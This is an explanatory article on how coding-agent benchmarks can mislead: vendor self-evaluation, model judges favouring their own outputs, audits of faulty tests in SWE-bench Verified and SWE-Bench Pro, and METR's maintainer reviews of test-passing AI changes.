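Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported that its product caught 82% of the bugs in a test of 50 pull requests from five repositories. When a competitor, Augment Code, ran its own evaluation on the same repositories, Greptile scored 45%, according to DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. DeepSource competes with both companies. If each score comes from about 50 independent bugs, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points. The two companies must have used different settings, grading rules or versions of the product, and either may have favoured itself.

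This can happen without dishonesty. A seller's engineers have more reason to suspect a broken set-up when their own product fails than when a rival's does, and they know better what to look for and how to repair it. Zencoder traced low Gemini scores to a crashing harness, but a seller competing with Google might have published those scores in good faith.

The best protection is to fix the rules in writing before seeing any results. They should cover the tasks, product versions, effort settings, time and money limits, number of runs, and what to do after a crash. Each competitor should be able to configure its own product, and the seller should publish every comparison it planned, including those it lost. An outside group can then rerun the test, preferably on new tasks. Qodo, another seller of code review, notes that three of the published tests in this field trace back to the same collection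 of 50 pull requests. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Model judges grading themselves or their relatives

A model judge may favour its own output because the style is familiar, or because it would make the same mistakes and so misses them. If the agent and the judge both default to putting leftover cents on the first instalment, the judge may reject a good solution that puts them on the last. Related models may share such habits, especially if one was trained on the other's output.

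*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied whether models favour their own writing, using summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models also favoured it more. Hiding which model wrote a text is therefore not enough to prevent this bias if the judge can recognise the style.

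A model can be right to prefer its own answers, since a strong model's answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answer was right. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, but they still tended to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Making them reason at length before the verdict reduced this tendency. Both studies used models older than any in Cursor's recent tables, so the size of the effect in current judges is uncertain.

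The usual remedy is to use a judge from another company. Huryn did this in Bug Hunt Bench and also hid the author's identity. Some judges may be stricter than others, so a builder can have two judges grade every change, as in this invented example.

| | Company X's agent | Company Y's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Company X's judge | 60% | 54% |
| Company Y's judge | 52% | 50% |

Judge Y is stricter with both agents, but this largely cancels out in the gap between each judge's two scores. Judge X puts its own company's agent six points ahead, and judge Y puts the same agent two points ahead. If each judge favours its own company's agent equally, the true lead is four points and each judge's bias is two points. If only one judge is biased, the true lead could be two points (if it is X) or six (if it is Y).

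People should also check a sample of the verdicts. Kumar reports an agreement of *κ* = 0.75 for the judge in SWE-PRBench, where *κ* (Cohen's kappa) is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If half of the correct verdicts are "yes", that means about one disagreement in every eight verdicts. The overall figure doesn't show whether most of the errors favour one company's models, so the builder should calculate *κ* separately for each company.

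### Developers grading against their own fix

On a small private benchmark, the grader is often the developer who wrote the reference fix. That person knows the code best, but has already decided what a good solution looks like and may mark down a different one that the brief allows. They may also read a change less carefully if it closely resembles their own. A developer who already pays for one of the agents, or has recommended it to colleagues, has another reason to want it to do well.

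Before the first run, the developer can list the behaviours a solution must have and the choices it is free to make. In the billing example, "instalments add up to the total" belongs on the first list, and "which instalment gets the extra cent" on the second. If a good solution later shows that a rule was wrong, the developer should change the rule and regrade every attempt, not just that one.

Someone other than the reviewer should remove the agents' names and shuffle the changes before grading. The reviewer may still recognise a model by its habits, such as needless `try` and `except` blocks. Asking the reviewer to guess which agent wrote each change, after giving a verdict on it, tests for this. With three agents, a reviewer who guesses correctly much more than a third of the time isn't really blind.

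The developer wrote the reference fix and so can't grade it blind, but a second reviewer can grade it unlabelled among the agents' attempts. A rejection would suggest that the reviewer is unusually strict or that the fix has a fault. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to judge 296 AI-written changes in place of an automatic grader. A small team can't grade that many, but two colleagues who each grade the same 20 changes will soon find out where their standards differ.

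## OpenAI's audits: how often harvested tests are wrong

Grading by hidden tests avoids the favouritism of human and model judges, but the tests can also be wrong. The developer who wrote the original fix usually wrote the tests too, to confirm that one fix. A correct change that works differently can therefore fail them (a false fail), and a wrong change can pass (a false pass). In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used public benchmarks of harvested tasks, and after each audit it advised against using the benchmark.

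### February: 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 of those 500 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) were faulty, meaning that their tests or brief made them extremely hard or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

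That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are bound to be common among those. The 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover 362 of the 500. Few of those 362 can have badly unfair tests, since o3 passed them consistently, but some may have tests so weak that they accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures can't detect. Even the minimum is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated for the whole set.

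The best score at the time was 80.9%, close to the 83.6% that a model would get by solving everything except the 82 faulty tasks. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the brief didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A faulty test can therefore reward contamination, because a model trained on the later code can supply a name that others would have to guess.

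OpenAI looked for the memorised solutions described earlier by giving GPT-5 each task with its reference fix, and up to 15 turns to draw out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's fix, including the line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recall. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

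### July: the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro

The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, reported that many tests barely checked the requested feature. Five months later, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

An automatic filter checked the briefs, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, agents inspected the repository and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers judged each task from the brief, the tests and the reference fix before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, which OpenAI summarises as about 30%. Unlike February's 59.4%, this estimate applies to the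 whole public set, provided the 445 unflagged tasks are sound.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The top score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which couldn't have happened if every model failed 30% of the tasks. Some broken tasks are easier because their tests are weak, and in others models can guess a missing detail or copy it from a leaked solution.

### Other counts of faulty tasks

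Other auditors have since examined whole benchmarks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two models from different companies compare every brief with its tests, and counted a task as unfair only if both models thought the tests would reject some reasonable solution. On tasks with known answers, the two models together caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required stronger proof in its audit of SWE-Gym, a set of harvested tasks for training agents. The auditing models had to write an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale AI's revision of SWE-Bench Pro.

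| Audit | Tasks covered | What counted | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | 138 of 500 in SWE-bench Verified | Nearly or wholly unsolvable | at least 16% |
| OpenAI, July | 286 of 731 in SWE-Bench Pro | Any breaking fault | 27% or 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | Tests reject a reasonable fix | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 in SWE-Bench Pro | Tests reject a reasonable fix | 35% |
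| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 2,265 in SWE-Gym | Tests reject a correct fix that a model wrote | 48% |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 in SWE-Bench Pro | Repaired or removed for any reason | 66% |

Of those 480 tasks, 223 needed changes only to grading files, such as a script that ran a whole repository's tests instead of the relevant ones. Faults in the brief or the tests were the main reason for repairing or removing 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

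A company's unaudited benchmark probably resembles SWE-Gym most, because nobody had screened SWE-Gym's tasks by hand for unfair tests. The 48% is the share of SWE-Gym tasks whose tests reject at least one correct solution, not the share of correct solutions that fail.

### Narrow, wide and weak tests, and misleading briefs

OpenAI calls a test *narrow* if it requires a detail of the implementation that the brief leaves open. In February it found narrow tests in 49 of the 138 tasks. In one task, the brief is to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, so they reject any solution without it, as the `allocate_cents` test does in the billing example.

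VentureBeat describes a similar case from SWE-Bench Pro. The original developer had reorganised a private helper function, one meant only for use by the surrounding code. An agent wrote the same logic directly where it was needed. This solution was valid, but it failed because the tests tried to import the helper. Narrow tests can also require an exact value. In a task from Django, a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The task only requires stopping the crash, but the tests accept only the text "0-0-0".

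*Wide* tests check behaviour that the brief doesn't mention, and they affected 26 of the 138 tasks. In one task, the original pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three reported problems with a single function. The brief describes one problem but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed only that one and failed. Company developers also often combine fixes in one pull request, so a private benchmark can easily pick up this fault by accident. OpenAI's July audit calls the same fault an incomplete brief, which is an equally valid description.

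Weak tests produce false passes. A task from the forum software NodeBB asks for people to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. In another task, Dan and colleagues found tests that covered only the error handling of a new cache, a store of recent results. A cache that never stores or returns anything passes them. The engineers in OpenAI's July audit thought weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put it at 4.1%. (Changes that pass sound tests and still aren't good enough to merge are a separate problem.)

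A misleading brief describes one behavior while the tests check for another. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the brief specifies one space and the hidden test expects two. Some tests are wrong because the original developer made a mistake. The software flipt once treated "is not one of" exactly like "is one of", and the tests from that change require the wrong answer. The developers later fixed the bug, but the harvested task still has the old tests.

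Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure how many correct solutions strict tests reject. They took 2,186 failed changes to tasks they had flagged in SWE-bench Verified, all from the top 30 entries on its leaderboard, and had a model loosen only the requirements that the brief didn't support. With the loosened tests, 61% of the changes passed. Because loosening any test lets more changes pass, they also made the model loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed changes passed, most of them on five tasks. If every newly passing change were correct, 28 of the 30 entries would move in the ranking. That is an upper limit, because loosened tests can also accept wrong changes. False passes distort the ranking too. In earlier work that Aggarwal and Hu cite, stronger tests rejected about 20% of the changes that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from its top 30 entries,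 and all 30 entries moved.

### Datacurve's measurements and DeepSWE

Datacurve, a startup, measured both kinds of error in May 2026. It drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, collected three attempts at each task from ten configurations, and had a model judge whether each change solved the problem. It did the same for DeepSWE, its own new benchmark.

| | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
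| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

These are shares of all attempts, so the tests in SWE-Bench Pro were wrong about a third of the time. If half of the attempts passed, the tests rejected 37% of the correct changes and accepted 25% of the wrong ones.

Datacurve had an interest in this result, since it was launching a competitor to SWE-Bench Pro. The verdicts come from a model. The sample is also only 30 tasks, so the 24% has a margin of error of about 15 points if the faults belong to whole tasks. Still, the direction of the result is believable, because SWE-Bench Pro's own makers and OpenAI have both found many faulty tests in it.

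DeepSWE may also have fewer errors, because its tasks aren't harvested. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote 113 new tasks for 91 open-source repositories, and wrote the tests by hand to check visible behaviour rather than a particular implementation. But Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran the reference solutions through DeepSWE's graders and found that four of the 113 failed. Kim didn't establish why. The cause could be faulty tasks, unreliable tests or a changed environment. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, so Datacurve's own check could have missed them.

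The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. Artificial Analysis made the switch because some models had copied solutions from the repositories' history, so closing that leak may have changed the ranking as much as better tests did.

### How grading errors can reverse a ranking

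Let *s* be the share of tasks for which a model writes a correct change, *a* the chance that the tests reject a correct change, and *b* the chance that they accept a wrong one. The expected score is

*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

If the tests' error rates, *a* and *b*, are the same for two models, the gap between the models' scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. The errors shrink the gap but don't change which model is expected to score higher. Suppose model A solves 70 of 100 tasks correctly, model B solves 65, and both error rates are 20%. A scores 62 and B scores 59, so a lead of five tasks becomes three.

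The models' ranking can reverse when the tests suit one model better. Suppose B tends to choose the same names as the original developers, perhaps because it was trained on more of their code, while A organises its solutions differently. The tests now reject 30% of A's correct changes but still reject 20% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes | 70 | 65 |
| Correct but rejected | 21 | 13 |
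| Wrong but accepted | 6 | 7 |
| Score | 55 | 59 |

B appears four tasks better although it is five tasks worse. Running both models again wouldn't reveal the error, because the same tests would reject the same kinds of solution. Adding more tasks of the same quality would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Checks for a private suite

The owner of a private benchmark can find most of these faults without OpenAI's resources.

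1. *Grade the reference fix and an empty change.* These are two of the three checks in the billing example, and the owner should repeat them whenever the environment changes. Kim's run over all 113 DeepSWE tasks took under an hour and cost less than a dollar. On Kim's first attempt every task failed, because Kim's own machine lacked a component that the grader needed. When everything fails at once, the set-up is the likely culprit.
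2. *Compare each test with the brief.* Aggarwal and Hu ask whether every correct fix would pass if competent developers wrote it from the brief alone. Two models can answer this cheaply, and even a one-paragraph version of the prompt caught 72% of the unfair tasks, against 81% for the full version on the same tasks.
3. *Have a colleague solve the task blind.* When Dan and colleagues rewrote a brief, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve it from the new text and pass the hidden tests. This is expensive, so a small team might do it only for tasks that the previous check has flagged.
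4. *Submit wrong changes on purpose.* A half-finished feature or a function that always returns the same value should fail. If it passes, the tests are too weak.
5. *Find out what happened to the fix later.* If the team reverted or corrected it within a few months, as flipt's developers did, the hidden tests may require a bug. A pull request that closed several tickets may have tests that are too wide.
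6. *Read successful runs as well as failed ones.* Failed runs are useful, and those of strong agents led Dan and colleagues to 39 suspect tasks that a reading of the briefs and tests had missed. But an owner who reads only failures will correct false fails and leave the false passes in.

An owner who finds an unfair test can repair the task by changing either the brief or the test. Dan and colleagues added the missing requirement to the brief and refused to loosen any test to match a brief. If stating the requirement would have given away the solution, they dropped the task. Databricks instead rewrote its tests by hand, which can make them too lenient. In one of Aggarwal and Hu's repairs, a test meant to check for a particular file path accepted any full path containing the right program's name.

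For a private benchmark, rewriting the test is usually better than adding names to the brief, because the names give the agent part of the design it would otherwise have to work out. After rewriting the test, the owner has to regrade every configuration's saved changes with it.

Repairs can change scores substantially. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain in Scale AI's revised benchmark. In one task, agents had to report the names of installed Mac applications, and the tests expected "Sample" where the brief led agents to answer "Sample.app". No configuration in the audit solved the task until the engineers added a few words to the brief, after which all five systems that tried it succeeded.

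### No leaderboard without an audit trail

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published coding leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would state how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did about leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. Publishers would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, and objects that OpenAI published its findings from both audits without labelling the individual tasks.

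That objection is strong. OpenAI's own models compete on both benchmarks, and without the labels nobody else can check its verdicts or recalculate the rankings on the sound tasks. OpenAI did release its annotators' ratings of individual tasks from its 2024 screening of SWE-bench, and two years later Aggarwal and Hu used them to measure how often their own judges were right.

The rule has limits. SWE-bench Verified had a better audit trail than most benchmarks, yet at least 16% of its tasks were faulty. OpenAI's agents and engineers chose overlapping fault categories in only 74% of cases, so two auditors' "clean" subsets may differ considerably. A seller can also write a thorough audit trail for a benchmark that favours its product.

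Publishing the unstated requirements of a live benchmark would reveal them to the next generation of models. A publisher could avoid this by releasing the fault labels immediately and the details only when it retires a task. Scoring only the clean subset makes a small suite's results less precise. If 11 of Fullscript's 36 tasks were faulty, the margin of error on the remaining 25 would be about a fifth wider, but that is still better than a narrower margin around a score that includes unfair tasks.

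With those exceptions, Ganhotra's rule is reasonable for anyone who publishes a ranking or uses one to sell a product. A team that uses its benchmark only internally can keep a much simpler record, with one line per task listing the checks the task passed, any changes to its brief or tests, and the date. When a new model fails a task that every other model solves, the team can check whether anyone has edited the task since the last run.

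## METR's maintainer reviews: passing tests and being merged

Even fair and accurate tests check only what the code does. A maintainer reviewing a pull request also considers whether the change fits the project, whether others will understand it, and whether it could cause trouble elsewhere. A change is mergeable if the people responsible for the code would accept it. METR has twice compared test results with mergeability, and both times many AI-written changes passed the tests but were not mergeable.

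### August 2025: one model, 15 changes

For its first study, METR took 18 issues from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a simple harness, and 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points, passed the hidden tests. The researchers then drew one attempt per issue at random and reviewed 15 of these by hand for five kinds of defect.

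| Defect | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or poor | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

Every change had at least three of the five defects, and none was mergeable as it stood. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up a string without splitting an emoji. Its code passed all 26 tests, but it did not use a helper function that the project already had, included needless type checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. The researchers estimated that someone could fix these problems in 15 minutes. For the four passing changes, they estimated an average of 26 minutes, a third of the 1.3 hours that an average issue had taken. By that rough estimate, an unmergeable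 change can still save a developer time if it is quick to review.

The result of zero is limited evidence. Only four of the reviewed changes had passed the tests, and by the Wilson method, zero out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as 49%. The reviewers worked for METR, not for the projects, and they didn't grade any human changes by the same rules. Both projects also demand more documentation and testing than most software projects do.

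### March 2026: four maintainers, 296 changes

The second study dealt with several of these problems. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. The changes came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

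The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of each project restored to its old state. They either accepted a change or requested changes to it, giving their main reason if they requested changes. They also estimated how close the change was to being mergeable, and noted how long the review took and how confident they were. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written the code. Because nobody had instructed the agents to clean up or write tests, the researchers had deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

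Several models had attempted each task, so a maintainer might have grown stricter after seeing the same problem repeatedly. The researchers therefore sent out the changes in batches that contained each task at most once, and compared verdicts between batches. They found no drift, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift of several percentage points per batch.

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that had failed the tests. The 31 failed changes, which covered 27 tasks, served as a check on this assumption. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one of those tasks. This rate is lower than audits of faulty tests by OpenAI and others might suggest, but a test that would reject some valid solutions may never be run on one of them, and the 31 changes weren't a random sample.

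### How a raw 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68% of them. A rejection is therefore weak evidence against any single AI-written change.

To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, the adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

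Averaged over the five models, the adjusted maintainer score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. Let *T* be the average test score and *M* the average share of tasks on which maintainers accepted the change:

- *T* − *M* = 34.9
- *T* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2

This gives a *T* of about 58% and an *M* of about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the changes that passed the tests. After adjustment, about 58% of the passing changes count as mergeable and 42% don't, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

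The published error bars leave out the uncertainty in the baseline itself. With 47 changes, the 95% Wilson interval for the 68% baseline runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted maintainer score anywhere from 29% to 42%. The size of the gap is therefore much less certain than its existence, since even 42% is well below 58%. The gap would disappear only if maintainers' true acceptance rate for human changes were as low as 39%.

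Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept one bad change in ten, the earlier formula for imperfect tests gives a truly mergeable share of about 51% instead of 58%.

The comparison probably makes the AI-written changes look worse, partly because maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes from their own project. The human fixes had also usually gone through rounds of comments and revision before the original merge, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore says that the study doesn't compare people and AI under equal conditions, and doesn't show that agents can't write mergeable code.

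### Why maintainers reject code their project has merged

Most of the rejected human changes were nearly good enough, so much of the disagreement was about minor fixes. On average, maintainers judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more.

Reviewers also disagree about larger matters in everyday work. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021), a study of two large open-source communities, describes a change to the Qt toolkit that one reviewer approved and another blocked as too narrow in scope. They argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the author abandoned the change.

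Le and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, had developers judge 189 bug fixes, most of them produced by repair programs. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 35 professionals took part, each fix got five independent verdicts, and all five agreed on only 118 fixes (62%). If every reviewer were equally reliable on every fix, each would have to be right about 91% of the time to produce that result, and any two would agree on about 84% of the fixes. The developers judged only whether each fix was correct, and reviewers who also judge style have more to disagree about.

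Some of this disagreement is carelessness. Le and colleagues invited developers who had voted against the majority to look again, and five of the eight who answered changed their minds. The invitation may have hinted that something was wrong, so this doesn't cleanly measure how often people contradict themselves, but it suggests that a single verdict is unreliable.

The 68% baseline could reflect such slips, a difference in taste between today's maintainers and those who merged the code, or standards that have risen since. The March study can't separate these explanations. It divided scikit-learn's changes between the project's two maintainers instead of having both review the same ones, and it reports no repeat reviews.

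METR also tried a lower bar to check whether fussiness about details explained the gap, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The results were very similar, with maintainer scores still about half the test scores, so maintainers weren't rejecting AI-written code only over minor details.

### Core function, breakage and code quality

The maintainers attributed most rejections to failures of core function, damage to other code, or poor code quality. In the billing example, an agent's change could pass all three tests and still have any of these problems. It might split invoices correctly but produce nonsense for a refund, where the total is negative. It might fix the lost cent by changing a rounding function that the tax report also uses, and so break the report. Or it might copy 40 lines from elsewhere in the program instead of calling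 the function that contains them.

The first two are bugs that the hidden tests missed, and an owner can add tests for them. Tests help little with the third, though automatic style checks catch some of it.

The reasons changes weren't mergeable varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more mergeable changes than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's would have failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

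GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost tied on the tests, with 61 and 63 passing changes in the review. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 when judged by the tests, but 2 minutes and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but they suggest that a team choosing between agents by tests alone could have missed a real difference.

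METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. This is plausible for rules that a team can write down, such as which formatter to run, but less certain for habits like writing too much code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites earlier work in which telling agents to keep their changes small barely helped. In the paper's own experiments, agents asked to audit their finished changes found 36% of the unneeded code, and a third of what they flagged was needed.

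### Whether the gap is growing

Between mid-2024 and late 2025, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, after adjustment. If that continued, test scores would become steadily more misleading. But the estimate depends heavily on which changes are included.

| Changes included | Gap in points (standard error) | Growth of the gap in points per year (standard error) |
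|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark when it was released, cuts the trend by more than half. On scikit-learn, the gap appears to shrink. METR therefore calls the evidence for the trend weak. The gap itself appears in every row. It is by far the largest for pytest, but one person judged all of that project's changes, so it isn't clear whether the project or the reviewer was unusually strict.

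The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that merge rates hadn't improved for over a year. It fitted several curves to the maintainers' results and compared them by Brier score, a measure of squared prediction error. A flat line did best, at 0.0100, and a gentle upward slope scored 0.0129. With only five models, such a small difference can't show that progress had stopped. The post also acknowledges claims that models released after the study were a further improvement.

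### What is known about newer models

No one seems to have repeated the blind maintainer review with 2026 models. Several studies measure something related. In FrontierCode, for example, automated graders apply criteria that maintainers wrote (Cognition, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

GitHub merge rates, an apparent substitute for maintainer reviews, did not clearly change when developers lost access to a higher-scoring model. A US export-control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users before, during and after the suspension with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points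 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

This doesn't show that maintainers would find the two models' code equally good. In a sample of 2,019 of these pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. In Hua's separate comparison of model upgrades, developers already got about 95% of their pull requests merged before they switched, which left little room for improvement. The four maintainers in the March study accepted only about 40% of changes that had passed tests, so an author merging their own code is not equivalent to a maintainer accepting it.

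Merged code can also fail to do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 merged performance fixes written by coding agents. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. For 17 of 28 fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show that the fix worked.

Goel and colleagues looked at unnecessary code, a common complaint about quality. They took 6,728 passing changes to SWE-bench Verified tasks from 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. They split each change into blocks, undid one block at a time, and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. By this measure, 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded. Like the maintainer study, this one has a human baseline for comparison, and about 14% of the blocks in the developers' own fixes were unneeded.

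The comparison depends on the method. When the researchers also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's fix did, the agents were 4.5 points worse than the developers instead of 2.3 points better. A model's rate of unneeded code on this benchmark was also unrelated to its test score.

Newer agents seem to write better tests than those in the 2025 study, where all four passing changes lacked adequate tests. In Goel and colleagues' data, 81.5% of the changes edited a test file. On the tasks where the researchers could check, the agents' added tests caught 68% of deliberately inserted bugs, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The two studies used different projects and standards, so this comparison is only suggestive. Debugging leftovers, which METR had to delete by hand, have become rare.

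It is also unclear how much the gap matters for productivity. METR had suggested that it might partly explain why experienced open-source developers in an earlier experiment took about 20% longer when they used AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a follow-up with newer tools gave unreliable results, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

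### Reviewing one's own suite

The owner of a private benchmark can copy most of the March design and improve on it in places. Suppose a company has 40 harvested tasks and wants to compare two agents. It could have one of its developers review all the agents' changes that passed the tests, mixed with 20 of the company's own past fixes.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Past human fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
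| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Passed the tests | 28 | 26 | 20 |
| Accepted by the reviewer | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Raw acceptance | 35% | 45% | 75% |
| Adjusted acceptance | 47% | 60% | 100% |

X leads by two tasks on the tests but trails by four after review. A four-task lead out of 40 may still be luck. Dividing both scores by the same baseline doesn't change which agent is ahead. But without the baseline, a manager might attribute X's 35% entirely to the agent, when it partly reflects the reviewer's strictness. The baseline is rough because it comes from only 20 fixes. Its 95% interval runs from 53% to 89%, so X's adjusted score could be anywhere from 39% to 66%.

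The owner should remove the agents' names and put every change in the same form, as a pull request with a short, neutral description, because some people reject AI-written code without evaluating it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found open-source maintainers who closed a pull request on principle, or for no stated reason except that it looked AI-generated. Agents may also describe their work more thoroughly than colleagues do, which would identify them to reviewers.

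The reviewer should not have written or approved any of the past fixes. If the pull request still contains its earlier commits, the owner can use the version the developer first submitted, before anyone commented on it. This compares a person's first attempt with an agent's, which METR's baseline didn't do. The tests that came with a fix should be kept only if the agents were also told to write tests.

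METR's maintainers reviewed changes without automated checks, because these no longer ran on the old code. A private suite already has a working environment for each task, so the owner can show the reviewer the usual test and style results. The owner can also send the reviewer's comments back to the agent and have the revised change reviewed. This second verdict is best recorded separately, since an agent that fixes everything after one comment may be more useful than one with slightly better first drafts.

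For every rejection, the reviewer should write down the main reason and estimate how many minutes a fix would take. The team can use these reasons to decide what to do next. If an agent keeps ignoring existing helper functions, the team can add an instruction to its context file and run the tasks again. If a change passes the tests but gets the core function wrong, the team needs to strengthen the hidden tests.

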